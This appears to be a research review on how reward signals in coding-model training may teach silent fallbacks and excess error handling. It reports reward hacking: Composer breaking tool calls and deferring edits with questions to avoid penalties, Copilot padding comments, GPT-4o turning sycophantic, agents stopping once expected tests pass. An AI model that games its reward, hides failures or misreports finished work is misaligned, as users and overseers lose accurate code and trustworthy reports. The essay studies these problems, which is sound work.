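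Raters who run a program can also judge how its output looks. *CriterAlign* (2026) used a language model to compare the reasons people gave for such votes with the reasons a model judge gave. According to its summary, people valued the look and completeness of the result more than the structure and maintainability of the code. A model wrote that summary, so it is only tentative evidence, but it suggests how a silent fallback could do well even with raters who run everything. If the warehouse connection drops during the trial, the fail-fast version shows an error page, while the fallback version shows a tidy shop with every product marked as sold out.

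### Language models as judges

Language models judge code more cheaply than people do, but comments and other surface details influence their verdicts too. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They then changed the solutions without altering what the programs did, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

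The simplest change was adding a comment with the words "correct code" at the top of the program. This reduced the share of incorrect Python programs that GPT-4o recognised as incorrect from 63.1% to 51.0%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. A comment that misdescribed the task instead led GPT-4o to reject many correct programs. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not eliminate the problem.

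Extra code had a less consistent effect. When Moon and colleagues added a function that the program never used, GPT-4o accepted fewer of the correct Python programs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of the incorrect ones. Judges therefore don't always treat more code as a sign of more care. None of the six changes in the experiment involved error handling.

Comments also lowered the accuracy of the reward-like models that Liu and colleagues trained to choose between programs. Two models trained on code without comments picked the correct program 63.0% and 59.5% of the time, but 59.1% and 53.3% of the time when the programs they compared had comments. Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem right, so they removed comments from part of their training data.

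A judge's prompt can bias its verdict even when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept both programs fixed and changed one cue at a time in the prompt, such as a hint about authority or length. The judges became more accurate when the cue favoured the right answer and much less accurate when it favoured the wrong one. The largest shift for a GPT-based judge came from distracting material in the prompt, which cut its accuracy at comparing sets of tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

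These judges also weigh the qualities of code differently from people. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) estimated how much weight each gave to different qualities. When the task was to edit existing code, the judges gave less weight than human users did to clear, unambiguous code. When it was to complete unfinished code, they gave more weight than human users did to whether the code worked. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore changes what the reward favours, as well as what it costs.

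### Training too hard on a reward model

A reward model is most reliable on programs like those its raters compared. As training raises the coding model's scores, its programs can become less like the ones the raters saw. After some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose the raters in the invented example only saw programs with one guard or none. The reward model has learned to give 0.85 points for a guard, but its training data had no comparisons showing what five guards are worth. If it adds 0.85 points for each guard, a program with five gains 4.25 points, about ten times the bonus for being correct. A person would probably find that program absurd, but no person reviews it during training.

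Karpathy's remark about models exploiting the reward model, quoted by Willison, was about this problem. Karpathy contrasted RLHF with games, where winning is an objective reward, and gave rewriting Java code in Python as an example of a task without one. He was giving a practitioner's view in August 2024 and offered no measurements.

Wen and colleagues did measure something close to it in a second experiment, on questions about long passages of text. They used a real reward model, trained on votes from a public website for comparing chatbots. Training a language model with it raised people's approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. Approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, partly because the language model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward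 model based on Stack Exchange votes led a language model to write longer and worse answers. Neither result concerns guards, but length is also a visible feature that a reward model can overvalue.

Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by penalising the coding model for moving far from its starting point, or by collecting new comparisons of its latest programs. New comparisons help only if raters notice what has gone wrong. If raters still prefer programs with the guards, the updated reward model will still score those programs higher. Developers can also test the reward model directly. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, removes formatting and padding from a preferred answer to see whether it still scores higher than the alternative.

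### Why use human judgement at all

Test suites miss much of what programmers want from code, such as readability and fit with the project. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects similar statements from the software literature. Fowler and Beck wrote in 1999 that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" for deciding which code needs restructuring. In a 2015 study of code review, most comments were not about functional defects. Buse and Weimer found in 2010 that people agree significantly, though far from completely, about which code is readable. Some of that disagreement is legitimate. The experts surveyed for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed that company and project requirements influence choices such as how much to comment.

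In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this extra component in more than 800,000 human votes on coding answers. They scored 31 language models on whether their programs passed functional tests and whether they followed added instructions about matters such as style, documentation and error handling, then compared the scores with ratings based on the votes. A combination of the two scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. The instruction-following score by itself matched the ranking of the models better than the test score did on everyday programming tasks, but worse on contest problems.

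This is decent evidence that votes contain information that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that voters care about style, because they never gave those instructions. A model that obeys a rule about line length is probably also better at doing what users ask, and voters may have been rewarding that.

### Do raters prefer error handling?

None of these studies tests raters' preference for try/catch by showing them the same program with and without it. Four of the 30 instructions used by Zhong and colleagues concern error handling, but their published correlations do not separate these four from the rest. These studies therefore provide no measurement to compare with the 70% in the worked example, and the true figure could be lower, even below 50%.

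Wen and colleagues found that their student raters often began by searching for lines likely to fail on unusual input, such as one that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer of these lines. A rater with this habit could well favour code full of guards against such failures. But the researchers did not count guards, and code that never reads past the end of a list may simply be better code.

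Other evidence suggests the opposite. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, developers gave much lower scores to runs that added unneeded defensive code. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, developers nearly always found the smaller repair easier to review. Liu and colleagues used a model to critique programs when building their training data, and told it to ignore missing input validation, which they listed as a trivial fault.

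But the developers in Luo and colleagues' study knew why the protection was pointless, so ordinary raters may still prefer code with guards. To test this directly, researchers could show people pairs of programs that differ only in a try/except block and tell half of them whether the failure can occur. If the uninformed raters preferred the block and the informed ones did not, the remedy would be to give raters more of the project to read.

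## Test-based rewards and code that hides its own failures

A test suite scores only what a program does, so a try/except block can raise the score by preventing a crash but not by making the code look careful. The evidence that models learned to swallow exceptions this way is mostly indirect.

Labs rely heavily on such tests. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), most RL training on code uses a binary pass-or-fail reward from running the program. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba trained one of its Qwen coding models. For tasks that the model answers in one go, the reward came from unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Other models wrote candidate tests, and the developers kept those that won the most agreement in a vote.

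### How a default value can earn a pass

Suppose a model writes the shop's product page, which shows a name, a price and a stock count, and its code misspells "units" when reading the warehouse's reply. The fail-fast version raises an exception before the page appears, so every test of the page fails, including those for the name and the price. With the silent fallback, the function returns 0 and the page appears. Only a test that compares the count with a known figure can catch the mistake, and even that misses it if the sample product is sold out.

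How much a fallback gains depends on three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the code inside the try block fails during the tests. When it does fail, let a be the chance that the version with the fallback still passes, and e the chance that the version without it passes, which can happen because some tests require an exception. If the two versions do equally well the rest of the time, then

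change in pass rate from adding the fallback = q × (a − e)

If q is 10%, a is 40% and e is 5% (invented values), the fallback raises the pass rate by 3.5 percentage points. If the tests never trigger a failure, q is zero and the fallback gains nothing. If enough tests require a visible failure, e is larger than a and the fallback lowers the pass rate. The gain also shrinks as a model makes fewer mistakes, because there are fewer crashes to hide.

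Nothing that happens after the tests can change the reward. By the time a maintainer spends two days tracing a false zero, training has already strengthened the model's tendency to write the kind of code that produced it. In their paper on ParanoiaEval, Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Oukhay and colleagues in which overengineering was a leading reason developers reverted code written by agents. Overengineering covers much more than fallbacks, but any revert comes too late to affect a test-based reward.

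### What a training update strengthens

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores each rollout relative to the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the rollout more or less likely, and its size decides how strongly.

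In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, four contain a guard, and three of those pass. Of the four without a guard, one passes. The reward is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Four rollouts pass and four fail, so the mean reward is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and each rollout's advantage equals its reward. The average advantage is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.5 for rollouts with a guard and (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5 for those without. The update therefore makes guards more likely, along with everything else in the successful rollouts, including variable names and comments.

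The calculation doesn't show why the guarded rollouts did better. The guards may have hidden crashes, or the result may be luck. If guards made no difference and four of the eight rollouts passed at random, at least three of the passes would fall on guarded rollouts in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%. Just as many arrangements favour the unguarded rollouts, so these accidents roughly cancel out over many groups. They don't cancel out if the model tends to add guards in the same rollouts in which it reads the task carefully. The careful reading then produces the passes, and training strengthens the guards as well.

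Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare crashes extra weight. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts pass and the other crashes because it lacks a guard. The mean is now 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.66, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.38 and the crash gets −2.65, which is seven times as large. On a task the model nearly always solves, a single crash therefore strongly discourages whatever that rollout contained, including its lack of a guard. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model, however many needless guards it contains.

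### An explanation inferred from finished code

Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes the habit of adding fallbacks in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. He had asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic, a job for an established clustering algorithm called the Louvain method. On such tasks, he writes, an agent will usually add a simpler method in case the algorithm fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone testing a new idea may then measure the fallback instead without realizing it. Goedecke's "best guess" is that the habit comes from RL, because code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed.

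*Good Software Doesn't Double Check*, a post on the blog Boris the Brave, makes a similar argument about redundant checks. Its example is a condition that confirms that a settings object has a "config" entry, that this entry has a "height", and that the height is a whole number, all before using it. The blogger thinks that RL rewards agents when their code works and does not penalise them for length or quality, so they learn to add as many checks as they can. But the lack of a penalty is not enough, because GRPO consistently reinforces checks only if they appear more often in rollouts that pass than in those that fail.

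Both writers inferred the cause from what agents produce, and both said they were guessing. Goedecke also found a forum thread in which other users blamed RL, but they couldn't see the training either. Their explanation is plausible because the product page shows that the incentive can exist. However, needless caution also appears where a test-based reward gives no incentive for it.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that check more than a task requires, for instance by rerunning a test that has already passed or running a whole suite when the user asked for one test. During training of a small 4-billion-parameter model, runs with extra checks passed 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for other runs. Among four leading models, runs with extra checks passed at least 98.8% of the time, and the others always passed.

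They call a point in a run a silent fork if the agent could either do only what the task needs or do too much, and every action leads to the same result. A pass/fail reward has no effect on the choice there. If every action has the same expected reward Q, the push on the model is Q multiplied by the sum of the changes in the actions' probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so those changes add up to zero, and the push is zero too.

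Test-based rewards could still contribute to silent fallbacks. At 316 of the 317 forks that Luo and colleagues examined in the small model's successful runs, neither choice changed the project's files, so both were bound to get the same test result. Adding a catch block, by contrast, changes the files and can turn a crash into a pass. But the study weakens the inference that tests must have rewarded caution because agents are too cautious, since the agents in this study were too cautious without any such reward.

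### Do weak tests teach bad code?

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight. In one set of runs, a program earned its reward by passing the problem's roughly three original tests. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests. The two sets of runs were otherwise identical.

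For one model, Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the weak tests rewarded but that failed the larger set of tests, and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. These mistaken rewards do not average out as random errors would, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

Yet the models did not learn to write more code of this kind. Over 400 training steps, its share stayed flat for two models and fell for the third, and the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training. On new problems, the first model scored only 0.20 percentage points lower after training on weak tests than after training on strong ones. One reason may be that a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training favors it only over programs that fail.

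Weak tests in this experiment seem to have let existing errors persist without creating new ones, which somewhat weakens the practitioners' explanation but does not refute it. Short puzzles rarely involve a network or a missing file, so a catch block has few failures to hide, and Zhang did not count catch blocks. Zhang also makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

### Rival explanations

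If models mainly imitate public code, they should use error handling about as often as people do, and an early comparison fits this. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found try/catch blocks in about 3% of both human reference solutions and model-written solutions. Models of that generation did not overuse try/catch on those tasks, which suggests that imitating finished code does not by itself cause the overuse. However, tutorials may contain more error handling than the reference solutions did, and similar rates do not show that the models put try/catch blocks in the right places.

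Imitation can also shape a model later, when developers train it to follow instructions. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared models before and after this instruction tuning on filling gaps in existing code. Extra or redundant code accounted for 10% of the sampled failures of the original Qwen2.5-Coder and 48% of those of its instruction-tuned version. For DeepSeek-Coder, the share rose from 42% to 94%. These percentages cover only failures, and the category is not specific to error handling. Still, instruction tuning apparently makes some models write too much code, so researchers who leave it out of a comparison could attribute to RL a habit the model already had.

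Human raters could have the same effect if they prefer code with guards, though no study has measured that preference directly. Labs often train one model on both human preferences and tests, and no one can tell from the finished model alone which of them produced a habit. To find out, a lab would have to save the model between the stages and count the guards in each version's code.

Goedecke also suggests that coding products may carry hidden instructions asking for robust code. ParanoiaEval cannot rule this out, because Luo and colleagues ran the models inside the companies' own coding tools. The study of silent forks used a bare setup in which the agent could only type commands. When the instruction didn't specify how much to check, the four leading models still checked too much in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs, so models can check excessively without a product's hidden prompt. Nobody has published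 the same comparison for fallbacks, although it would be cheap to run.

Agents may also just be cautious because they do not know what the user wants. When the instruction stated how much checking was needed, the same four models exceeded it in only 2.6% to 21.4% of runs. Luo and colleagues use somewhat different thresholds for the two rates, so the size of the drop is approximate, but it is too large for the thresholds alone to explain. At the forks, agents that had been told the limit took the excessive option in at most 27.2% of samples. Without a stated limit, they took it in 81% to 91% of the cases where they chose to test, check or submit at forks involving the full suite.

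Reasonable caution explains guards in the code less well. In ParanoiaEval's avoidance tasks, agents guarded against failures that the project had ruled out almost as often as against possible ones. Agents that judged risk well should at least catch problems that the task description leaves out. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested this with changes from 35 open-source projects. Eleven models completed 60.7% of the stated tasks on average but dealt with the unstated defects in only 14.8%. Agents can therefore have good reason to worry about failures but guard against the wrong ones. The benchmark did not penalise unneeded guards, so it cannot show whether the models that caught more defects also added more such guards.

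### Error handling before and after reinforcement learning

Counting guards in the same model's code before and after RL would settle much of this, but no such count seems to have been published. The nearest is in an appendix to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It reports how often four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in an RL run, used try/except on short Python tasks. All four rates were similarly close to the same end of the scale from 0% to 100%, but none reached it.

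These counts show no sign of a steady rise in error handling over this stretch of training. But the earliest version had already been through some RL, so the habit could have formed before the first count. The researchers also compared try/except with code that stops on a broken assumption, and did not assess whether each catch was needed. Luo and colleagues tracked excessive checking through 12 rounds of RL on the small model and found no clear change, but their reward penalized it, so their run does not show what a plain pass/fail reward would do.

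An experiment based on Zhang's design could settle the question. Researchers would train two copies of an instruction-tuned model on the same tasks, in which files go missing and connections drop, and change only the tests. One suite would accept any output that lets the program continue, while the other would check that failures reach the caller. If unneeded guards increased only under the lenient suite, the practitioners would be right. If they increased under both or neither, something else would be the cause. Counting guards before instruction tuning would also show how much of the habit the model had learned by imitation.

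### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail code that does everything the task asked. OpenAI found many examples in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and writes a fix. Hidden tests, which usually come from the developers' own change to the project, then check that fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. That rate does not apply to all 500, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the set.

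In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

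If a hidden test covers a case that the task description omits, only a program that happens to handle that case can pass. Training on many such tasks would reward models for adding things nobody asked for, including the guards found in over-cautious code. This is an inference from how the reward works, since OpenAI audited a benchmark and did not train a model on the flawed tasks.

Overly specific tests have a different effect under GRPO. If all eight rollouts fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one passes because the model has memorised the original solution, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and training strongly reinforces it. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 rely on this kind of memory in a task whose tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.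 Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, these models passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

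Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little. Engineers most often named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. Such tests let incomplete fixes through, and a silent fallback is most likely to be rewarded under them. Training sets can have the same fault. Zhang cites Rajan's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, which found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

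### Stopping once the expected tests pass

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports a related problem from training and evaluating large coding agents. In its written reasoning, an agent would work out which tests the evaluation would probably run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests of its own and declared the task finished once they passed, even though it had not covered unusual cases or met the real requirement. The agent did not tamper with anything, so a monitor that looks for cheating would not have flagged it. Fu found that the problem tends to get worse in larger models and that better example answers, or forcing the agent to continue, often help. Fu attributes the problem to the model's guesses about its grader but says the underlying cause is still unclear.

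This is one practitioner's account, without published rates. It seems to conflict with the study of silent forks, in which agents tested too much and none of the four leading models submitted before running a required check. The difference may come from the tasks, since Luo and colleagues mostly set small jobs that named the test to run, while Fu describes long ones in which the agent has to decide what counts as finished. An agent can run the same easy test repeatedly and still leave most of the requirements untested.

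Pass/fail rewards give the model little reason to do more than pass the tests. If two rollouts both pass, they get the same advantage, even if one covers every requirement and the other covers only the tested ones. Further edits also risk breaking code that already works.

A silent fallback makes an agent more likely to stop early, because it hides failures from the agent as well as from the user. Suppose the agent checks the stock function with a quick test that expects a number. If the function's request to the warehouse is wrong, the fail-fast version crashes, and the error message gives the agent a reason to keep working. The version with the fallback returns 0, the test passes, and the agent stops, even though the function has never reached the warehouse.

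## Rewards drawn from how developers use the product

Test suites and paid raters evaluate code from outside the project it belongs to. Developers who use a coding product evaluate its code while doing their own work, and their opinions show in what they accept, keep, delete or complain about. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, trains on this feedback. Cursor, GitHub, Alibaba and OpenAI all report improvements from user feedback, but each company measured its own results.

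### One keypress as a verdict

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

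expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only if p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current model, because an older version may have made suggestions that the current one never would. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains on them, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. It reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and benefited by having fewer bad ones to dismiss.

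Keypresses are only a rough measure of what programmers think of a suggestion, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer studies the code for 11 seconds, and full approval when a programmer accepts it at a glance.

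### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, its agent model. Composer edits files and runs commands, so one keypress is not enough to show what a user thinks of its work. Its main training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can reproduce the user's computer well, but that the user is much harder to simulate.

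Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs the new version on its benchmarks and releases it if no scores are significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

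In an A/B test, Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. It reports that the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and that latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't define how long an edit must last to count. If a hypothetical 20% of messages had expressed dissatisfaction before and the 3.13% drop is relative, the new rate would be 19.4%. Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, but it probably rewards something close to the first two measures. In that case, the test mainly confirms that training improved the measures it targeted.

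### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Agents act through tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Under the training formula that Cursor published for Tab, discarding a broken call has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so breaking the call is the better choice. At a 70% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of +0.4 and becomes the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, even an attempt that will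 almost certainly fail is better than a broken call. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but reinforcement could produce this pattern without any intention.

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Cursor calls a "quirk" in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor spotted the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but didn't say what the change was. Penalising every question, as Cursor had penalised every broken call, would have discouraged the useful ones too.

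Tab's reward also deliberately lets the model avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns a reward of 0. This is sensible for Tab because nobody asked it for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has requested work and is waiting for it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users object, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. This helps when users can tell that something went wrong. A silent fallback hides the failure from them, and it may even increase the share of edits that persist.

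### Turning complaints into labels

Cursor doesn't explain how it recognises that a message expresses dissatisfaction. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes one method. Senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work, and a language model labelled each of their replies as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the assistant's previous response. "No, revert it" counts as negative, and so does repeating a request in different words. The labelling model had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded whether the verdict was fair, since people sometimes reject work that did exactly what they asked.

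The labels cover 535,737 exchanges. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next task. Of the negative labels, 56.6% were for mistakes in carrying out the work and 21.1% were for misunderstandings.

The team used these labels to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 54.2% with training that imitated every response equally, and 28.1% of tasks on an internal benchmark, up from 14.8%. The complaints therefore contained useful information about correctness. Leaving the rejected responses out of training worked worse than imitating every response, apparently because the rejected ones also contained useful material.

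For neutral responses, the method trains the model to imitate its own output, which can reinforce faults that developers don't notice. If an engineer misses the fact that the stock function returns made-up zeros, the exchange will probably get a neutral or positive label, and the model will learn to write more code like that function.

The team chose not to train a reward model on these verdicts, although one would have been cheap to use at scale. They expected it to replace varied and often unstated wishes with a fixed approximation that a stronger model would learn to exploit.

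### GitHub's metrics and the excess comments

GitHub's Copilot also suggests code as programmers type. The original version aimed for the highest acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. It releases a new model only if such measures improve significantly in A/B tests.

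During RL, GitHub's completion model was rewarded for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Quality meant valid code in the project's style, relevance meant fit with the surrounding code and the file's purpose, and helpfulness meant saving effort and using up-to-date libraries. GitHub's evaluations use a language model to score completions on criteria with the same names, but the company doesn't say whether that language model also supplied the training reward.

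An early version of GitHub's completion model, trained with RL, favoured longer completions and added too many comments, which GitHub describes as "reward hacking". GitHub then added guardrails that penalise unnecessary comments. The problem resembles the complaint that models overuse try/catch, because a habit that makes code look careful appeared during RL and GitHub attributes it to the reward. GitHub doesn't publish how many comments the model wrote before and after the change, or identify which part of the reward favoured them. For the finished model, it reports 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

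Counting retained characters introduces a bias toward longer code. The stock function that returns made-up zeros is six lines long, and the fail-fast version is three. If programmers accept and keep whichever version they are given, the longer one earns a higher score.

GitHub has a second model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. According to GitHub's post on next edit suggestions, a large reasoning model grades the suggestions during RL, using criteria that staff revise as they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. Developers influence the training through their complaints. When they said that the model suggested too much, for example, GitHub added training examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing. GitHub compares finished candidates by how often users accept or hide their suggestions. It tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer and found none good enough to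 release. The next release, in November, made 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. This is much like Tab's result, although GitHub did not use acceptances as the reward. Choosing among finished models can still favour a bad habit that users like, but far less strongly than a reward that shapes every update.

### When users like the wrong thing

User approval can mislead even when users give it explicitly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main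 reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users who tried the model in A/B tests had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are favourable. In its first statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

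The case concerns conversation, where the difference between a pleasing answer and a good one can be easy to see. It is still relevant to Cursor's figures, because an A/B test that measures users' approval can't detect a fault that users approve of.

### What users notice, and when

Users quickly notice an agent that is slow, misunderstands the request or breaks something they are looking at. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' commits (changes saved to the project's history).

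User feedback may also discourage some needless guards. Developers in the ParanoiaEval study were much less willing to accept work that contained them, but these developers read the work carefully and knew why the guards were unnecessary.

In data from Baumann and colleagues, a reward for code that survives into commits would have favoured the sessions with more security weaknesses per line. In the sessions they call vibe coding, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's output reached the commits, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect either better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The two kinds of session may also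 have involved different tasks.

The formula for the effect of a fallback on test results, q × (a − e), also applies here. In this case, q is the chance that the code fails while the user is trying it, a is the chance that the user keeps a version that hides the failure, and e is the chance that the user keeps one that crashes. Users notice a crash more easily than an incorrect zero, so a is probably larger than e, in which case the fallback increases the expected reward.

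The damage mostly comes too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the warehouse changes the format of its replies once every 100 days on average, the chance that it does so in that first hour is about 1 in 2,400. In nearly every case, the user keeps the function and training rewards it before the shop starts to show everything as sold out.

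Waiting longer would catch more of these failures, but even survival over months is an uncertain guide to quality. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's but was about 1.5 times as likely, at any given time, to be changed to fix a defect. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same study design to their own data, the result for defects depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. For code from one agent, Devin, even changing how lines were tracked and counted could affect whether it seemed to last longer than human code or not as long. A company that rewards persistence has to make the same choices, such as whether renaming a variable counts as keeping the edit.

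Delayed feedback is also a problem because Cursor needs reactions to the current model. Cursor expects agents to work on their own for longer, with users judging a finished result every few hours instead of a single edit. This should make feedback less frequent but clearer. A silent fallback, however, can take months to cause trouble. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 430 versions of Composer in 90 days, so a complaint that arrived after three months would be about a model it had replaced long before.

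## Whether models learn a habit or learn what the grader wants

If tests, raters or product users reward unneeded guards, a model could learn a fixed habit of writing them. It would add a try/except whenever its code fetches a stock count from the warehouse, no matter who judges the result. Alternatively, the model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and write that. It would then add guards for a grader it expected to like them and write fail-fast code for one it expected to dislike them.

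A model can form a habit without any notion of a grader, because RL strengthens whatever appears in high-scoring rollouts. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it both collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

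Højmark and colleagues, the Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers who counted try/except in o3's code, study the alternative to habit, which they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model can state when asked and that can affect its behaviour. The grader may be a test suite during training, a benchmark's scorer or a monitor used in deployment. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting, so a model may ignore graders in ordinary chat but reason about them in a coding task that resembles its training.

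### Why the difference stays hidden

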